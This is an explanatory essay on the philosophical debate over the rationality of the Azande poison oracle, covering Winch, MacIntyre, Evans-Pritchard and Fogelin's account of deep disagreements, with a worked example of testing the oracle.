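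But a verdict can guide action and still be true or false. A traveller uses a signpost to decide which way to walk, and she will stop trusting it if it sends her into a bog. The Azande used a second chicken to check the first, appealed from one oracle to another and asked about spearing the moon. These practices are much easier to explain if they wanted true verdicts than if they only wanted to be told what to do. The philosopher H. O. Mounce raises a more general worry in an article with the same title as Winch's. He suspects that philosophers have used Wittgenstein's notion of a language game, a practice with its own rules for using words, in ways Wittgenstein would have rejected, such as protecting religion from outside criticism.

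### MacIntyre on changing one's mind

Winch was also replying to Alasdair MacIntyre, who had argued that we can't explain why a society accepts certain standards without judging, by our own standards, whether they are rational. MacIntyre thought people could rationally hold the Azande's beliefs only if they had no science or technology from which to learn what makes a method effective. He therefore excused those beliefs by a test the Azande did not have.

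One of MacIntyre's examples was Australian Aboriginal people who carried a stick or stone that they treated as its owner's soul. If a man lost his, he anointed himself as people anoint the dead. MacIntyre found the idea of carrying one's soul around incoherent. Winch compared the man to a lover who carries a lock of his beloved's hair and asks her forgiveness when he loses it, and whose behaviour nobody would attribute to a false theory about hair.

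The comparison makes the practice much easier to understand, but it fits the oracle poorly. People use the oracle to find out who has made a child ill, and then punish that person, but the lover doesn't use the lock of hair to make such decisions.

MacIntyre's most serious objection drew on seventeenth-century Scotland, where people began to ask whether there were any witches. If that question makes sense only within a practice, it is hard to say which practice they were asking it in. The old practice took witches for granted, and the new one hadn't yet replaced it. MacIntyre thought that people who knew both practices could find independent grounds for judging between them. A defender of Winch can answer that the Scots already had much in common with both sides, including the Bible and the law courts, and drew on that. The answer is plausible, but anyone who gives it must concede that practices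 overlap enough for people to argue their way from one to another.

### Are all the members of a clan witches?

Evans-Pritchard also thought he had found a contradiction in Azande beliefs. The Azande held that witchcraft was a substance in the body, which a man inherited from his father and a woman from her mother. Relatives could have a dead man cut open to see whether he had it. Since a Zande clan consisted of people related through the male line, it seems that either every man in a clan had the substance or none did. The Azande saw the point of this argument but did not accept that whole clans were witches.

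The Azande resemble the Tortoise, who granted every premise and refused the conclusion, but they could give reasons for refusing. A man whose kinsman turned out to be a witch could claim that the kinsman was illegitimate. The Azande also distinguished active witchcraft from witchcraft that lay "cool" in someone who had never used it. They asked the oracle whether a certain man was bewitching them now, so for most purposes it didn't matter who had the witchcraft substance.

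Winch thought that the mistake was Evans-Pritchard's, because he pressed Zande ideas in a direction the Azande would never take them. Winch borrowed Wittgenstein's example of a game that the first player can always win by a simple trick. Once somebody points out the trick, it is no longer a game. But the Azande heard the argument about clans and carried on as before, which suggested to Winch that they had never been playing the theoretical game in which the contradiction matters.

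The sociologist David Bloor offered a different defence. He imagined a visiting anthropologist who learns that we call people murderers if they kill deliberately, and concludes that we must regard bomber pilots as murderers. We would follow the reasoning but reject the conclusion, because we distinguish killing in war from murder. Some of us might have to work out that distinction on the spot. The Azande could likewise have said more about inheritance if they had needed to. Under Davidson's principle of charity, we should look for such a distinction before attributing a contradiction to them.

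Bloor's comparison works only if the distinction is available and people would accept its consequences. Illegitimacy could excuse a few clansmen, but a clan that used the excuse often would have to admit that it was hardly a clan. "Cool" witchcraft works better because it allows that every clansman has the substance but denies that this makes him dangerous. The case also resembles the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which a long series of small steps that each look harmless leads to an absurd conclusion. Most people who hear that puzzle don't accept the conclusion but don't know which step to reject, and we don't usually call them irrational for it.

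None of this makes the oracle reliable. The Azande could be consistent about witchcraft and still wrong about chickens.

### Where Wittgenstein thought reasons end

In *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the last eighteen months of his life, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines people much like the Azande. In sections 608 to 612 he asks whether it is wrong to let physics guide his actions, and says that relying on physics is just what we call having a good ground. He then imagines people who don't see it that way and who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. He asks whether, if we call them wrong, we are using our own practice as a base from which to combat theirs.

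Wittgenstein says that when two irreconcilable principles meet, each side calls the other fools and heretics. He doesn't say we should leave people who consult the oracle alone. He would give them reasons, but he wonders how far those would go, and adds, "At the end of reasons comes persuasion." His example is missionaries converting people to their religion.

Missionaries have used arguments, schools, medicine, music and sometimes soldiers, so the example leaves open what persuasion involves. Earlier in the notes, Wittgenstein imagines a king who has grown up believing that the world began with him. An Englishman might change the king's view, and Wittgenstein remarks that the simplicity or symmetry of a view sometimes convinces people. Unlike someone whose beliefs are changed by a drug, the king looks at a new picture of the world and finds it better, though he may have no premise from his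 old picture that supports it. In *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, Godden uses cases from Wittgenstein to argue that reason can help settle such disagreements.

### Fogelin's deep disagreements

The American philosopher Robert Fogelin turned these remarks into a general claim in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). In a normal argument, people share many beliefs and agree about how to settle their differences. Two accountants who get different totals, for example, can check each other's figures. In a deep disagreement, people lack this shared background because they differ over the principles that would settle the matter. Fogelin thought argument fails in these cases because such disagreements "undercut the conditions essential to arguing".

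In his sense, the parties to a deep disagreement may be calm, willing to listen, consistent, well informed and free of bias, and a bitter quarrel may not be deep. His examples were abortion and preferential treatment for members of disadvantaged groups. People who agree on all the biology may still dispute whether a foetus has the moral standing of a person, and their views on that may depend on their beliefs about God, souls and the value of life. For disagreements like these, he endorsed Wittgenstein's view that persuasion takes over.

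Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replied that the situation was less alarming, because people who share too little at the start can look for neutral ground and build up common beliefs as they argue. Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, went further and argued that they don't need common beliefs about the topic, but do need shared commitments about how to argue, such as listening and answering objections, and the ability to keep to them.

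Feldman (2005) argues in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* that two people can resolve a disagreement rationally without either of them winning. If they examine everything and find that it supports neither side, the rational response is for both to suspend judgment, and that resolves the disagreement. Henderson (2020) replies that Feldman relies on one reading of Fogelin. On another reading, Fogelin's main concern is the common ground that argument needs, and telling people when to suspend judgment doesn't address that.

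Suspending judgment is also of limited use to a Zande prince who has to either punish an accused man or let him go. If the prince suspends judgment about the oracle, he may well let the man go, but only if he already thinks a court should not punish people without good evidence.

Larry Wright and Dale Turner separate Fogelin's modest claim, that argument can't settle some disputes, from the more radical claim that nothing rational can. Someone who moves to another country and gradually sees the point of its customs may be responding rationally to her experience, though nobody has given her an argument for them. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees with Fogelin that some disagreements have no rational resolution, but thinks such a disagreement could be about a single proposition rather than a whole system of beliefs.

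Barris (2018), in *Deep Disagreement and the Virtues of Argumentative and Epistemic Incapacity*, agrees with Fogelin and goes further. Barris holds that Fogelin's critics rely on methods of argument that a deep disagreement would itself call into question, and that each side's position is literally unintelligible to the other. The poison oracle is a poor example of such unintelligibility, because Evans-Pritchard understood it well enough to use it in his own household.

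### Trying to argue about the oracle

Suppose Ruth wants to convince a Zande elder that the oracle is no better than a coin toss. The elder already accepts more of what she needs for her argument than Fogelin's account suggests. He agrees that a good oracle doesn't contradict itself, and that a batch of poison is bad if it gets the question about the moon wrong. So she can hide a stone in one of two pots and ask the oracle which pot it is in. If she repeats this ten times, an oracle that is no better than a coin toss has only one chance in 1,024 of being right every time.

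The oracle gets five right, and the elder says the batch is bad. They try again with poison that has passed the moon test, and it gets four right. The elder says a witch spoiled it after it passed. Ruth can't refute this, and she does something similar. If a thermometer reads 60 degrees in boiling water, she decides that it is faulty and still trusts thermometers in general.

Unlike the elder, Ruth can usually find a thermometer that works. If every batch fails and the elder blames witches every time, he can keep believing in the oracle, but he can't use it for what he wanted. An oracle that witches can spoil at any moment, without anyone noticing, can't tell him who is guilty. This argument relies only on his own aim and his own explanation, so although he might reject it, he would have to weigh it first.

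Ruth will find it harder to argue the elder out of his belief in witchcraft. He can give up the oracle and still believe that witches spoiled it, since he would expect witches to cause such failures. Ruth thinks the failures are an ordinary result of giving strychnine to chickens. The two may have no agreed way to decide between these explanations, which makes Fogelin's claim look much stronger here. Even so, their deadlock would be over one belief, as Davson-Galle suggests, and they would still share most of their ordinary reasoning.

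The Azande eventually stopped using *benge*, but there is no sign that an argument like Ruth's persuaded them to. The colonial courts had refused to accept its verdicts, which limited their use but gave no one a reason to doubt them. Markó, in *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic*, reports that people still speak of *benge* with sorrow and have adopted the *dabaya*, an oracle from a neighbouring people. Its operator cuts a chicken's throat and reads the verdict from where the bird dies and how its body lies.
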